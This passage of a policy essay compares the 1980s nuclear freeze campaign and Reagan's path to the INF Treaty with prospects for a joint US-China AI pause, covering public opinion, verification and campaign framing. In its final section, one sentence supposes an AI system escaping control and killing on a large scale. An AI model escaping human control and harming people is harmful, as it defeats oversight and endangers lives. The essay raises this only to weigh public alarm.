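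In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states with 59% of the vote. If voters resembled the adults in the polls, at least 31% of voters supported both Reagan and a freeze. Many of them probably cared more about the economy, but Reagan's message had also changed, and by 1984 a voter who feared nuclear war could think that he did too. In April 1982, weeks after the freeze resolution reached Congress, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters, "I'm with you."

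Reagan never negotiated a freeze, but in December 1987 he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also let inspectors from each country visit the other's missile sites. Four years earlier, about three quarters of Americans had thought the Soviets would never accept such inspections. They may have been right about the Soviet leaders of 1983, but they were wrong about what the Soviets would accept by 1987. Similarly, when Americans now say they don't trust China to comply with an AI agreement, their answers may not predict what China will do.

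### Who or what moved Reagan

Historians disagree about how much the campaign influenced these events. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), and Wittner credit public pressure with moving Reagan towards talks. Their best evidence comes from administration officials. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials saw the freeze as a possible threat in the 1984 election and organised "a huge effort" against it. David Gergen, the communications director, recalled that many colleagues thought it "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". George Shultz, the secretary of state, remembered Reagan saying in late 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

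The timing of events in 1982 is also consistent with the freeze movement having pushed the Reagan administration toward arms talks. The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution appeared on 10 March. On 31 March Reagan called for deep reductions in nuclear weapons, in a statement that the New York Times attributed to pressure from the movement. A detailed proposal followed in May, and talks on long-range weapons opened at the end of June. The administration had already been preparing for talks, so the movement may only have sped them up.

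Talks on missiles in Europe began earlier still, in November 1981, before the freeze had much support in Congress. History News Network describes how the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pressed Reagan to negotiate, and quotes Reagan's recollection that disarmament sentiment in Europe was one of the reasons. That was also public pressure, but it came from Europeans and reached Reagan through allied governments, so the talks can't be credited to American polls.

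Others point to Reagan's own beliefs. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had long wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. This would explain why he went further than his advisers wanted or the freeze campaign had asked, but not why he had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change in Reagan's Soviet policy to January 1984 and attributes it largely to his growing fear of an accidental nuclear war. If Fischer is right about the date, Gorbachev can't have caused the change, because he didn't take power until March 1985.

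Gorbachev has a much stronger claim to credit for the treaty itself. The Soviets had walked out of the missile talks with the United States in November 1983, and the two countries reached an agreement only after he became leader. By then the freeze campaign was fading. Wittner replies that Gorbachev met Western peace activists and took up their ideas, and quotes him saying in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements. But Gorbachev was speaking to an American newspaper and had good reason to flatter a Western audience. He also led a country that could hardly afford the arms race.

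Supporters of the military build-up say that this economic strain was its purpose. An essay from ZNetwork cites George Bush's claim that the Russians "couldn't keep up" and that the Cold War would have continued if Washington had listened to the "freezers". The terms of the INF Treaty help this argument. Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles it covered in November 1981, and Moscow refused until after American missiles had arrived in Europe. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out and left some 300 new Soviet ones in place. However, the Soviets left the talks when the first American missiles arrived, and the same pressure produced an agreement only after the Soviet leadership had changed.

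Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, observes that historians of Reagan mostly play down the freeze movement, while its former members have written much of its history. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, which seems right about the treaty. There is good evidence that the public influenced when Reagan began to talk about negotiating and how he spoke about nuclear war. There is only weak evidence that it influenced the treaty he eventually signed, which depended on the Soviet leader as well.

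### How far the precedent applies to AI

Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and people had seen films of hundreds of tests, but nobody has seen an AI system escape and kill on a large scale. In late 1982, a quarter of Americans named war or the arms race, unprompted, as the country's biggest foreign policy problem. Few name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, although that is a harder test because AI has to compete with domestic issues. The contrast with AI weakens the precedent considerably. If the freeze drew fewer votes than bottle deposits at the height of public alarm about nuclear war, a joint AI pause might get little attention.

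A freeze could also have saved money. Lowenthal and Freedman calculated that it would affect at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion requested for strategic forces in 1983, and marchers in New York called for spending on "human needs" instead. A freeze would not have delayed consumer products, but an AI pause would delay products that people want and might hurt their savings, so its opponents would have an argument that Reagan lacked.

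Rough parity made the freeze easier to defend. Hatfield put the totals at over 9,000 American warheads and 7,000 Soviet ones, while the Soviets had more launchers and larger missiles. With arsenals that size, cheating had to be extensive to matter, since 90 hidden warheads would have added about 1% to either side's stock. A secret AI project could matter far more if it produced systems that helped build better ones. American companies also make the strongest public AI models, so a pause today would preserve an American lead rather than parity. That should make a pause easier for Americans to support than the freeze was, provided they believe they are ahead, but harder for Beijing to accept.

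Missiles were easier to count than AI systems, but the nuclear freeze also raised doubts about verification. Earlier treaties limited launchers because satellites could see them. The freeze would have banned production as well, which Lowenthal and Freedman considered difficult to monitor. Hatfield answered that a total ban is simpler to check than a limit, because any testing or production would suggest a violation. This argument is weaker for AI because data centres would go on running existing models during a pause. Inspectors who saw a busy building would still have to find out what its chips were doing.

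The freeze campaign was better organised than the campaign for a joint AI pause has been so far. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze, along with 25 national unions and most of the large churches. Opponents of data centres have won similar local victories, but their demand is unilateral and mostly about electricity. Forsberg's first achievement was to persuade people who already wanted an American halt to ask for a mutual one. Someone would have to do the same with the data-centre movement, and it isn't obvious that people worried about their electricity bills would care what China does.

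AI campaigners would also need a single demand. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits much of the freeze's success to its simple demand that both countries stop where they were, together. AI campaigners now ask for pauses, bans on superintelligence, safety standards and treaties, and "where we are" has no agreed meaning when a developer can improve an existing model without building a larger one. But politicians can adopt the wording of a simple demand and change the policy, as the Jackson-Warner resolution showed, and "guardrails" would be even easier to adopt this way than "freeze".

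Two differences make the precedent more encouraging. First, Americans in 1982 ranked the Soviet Union below every other country they were asked about, whereas they have lately been warming to China. If 72% could support a freeze with the Soviets, dislike of China is unlikely to prevent an AI agreement. Second, the heads of several leading AI companies have asked for a common slowdown, which gives a president who wants one some protection against the charge that only dupes and foreigners support it. Reagan could make that charge against a movement of clergy, doctors and students, but it barely reduced support for the freeze.
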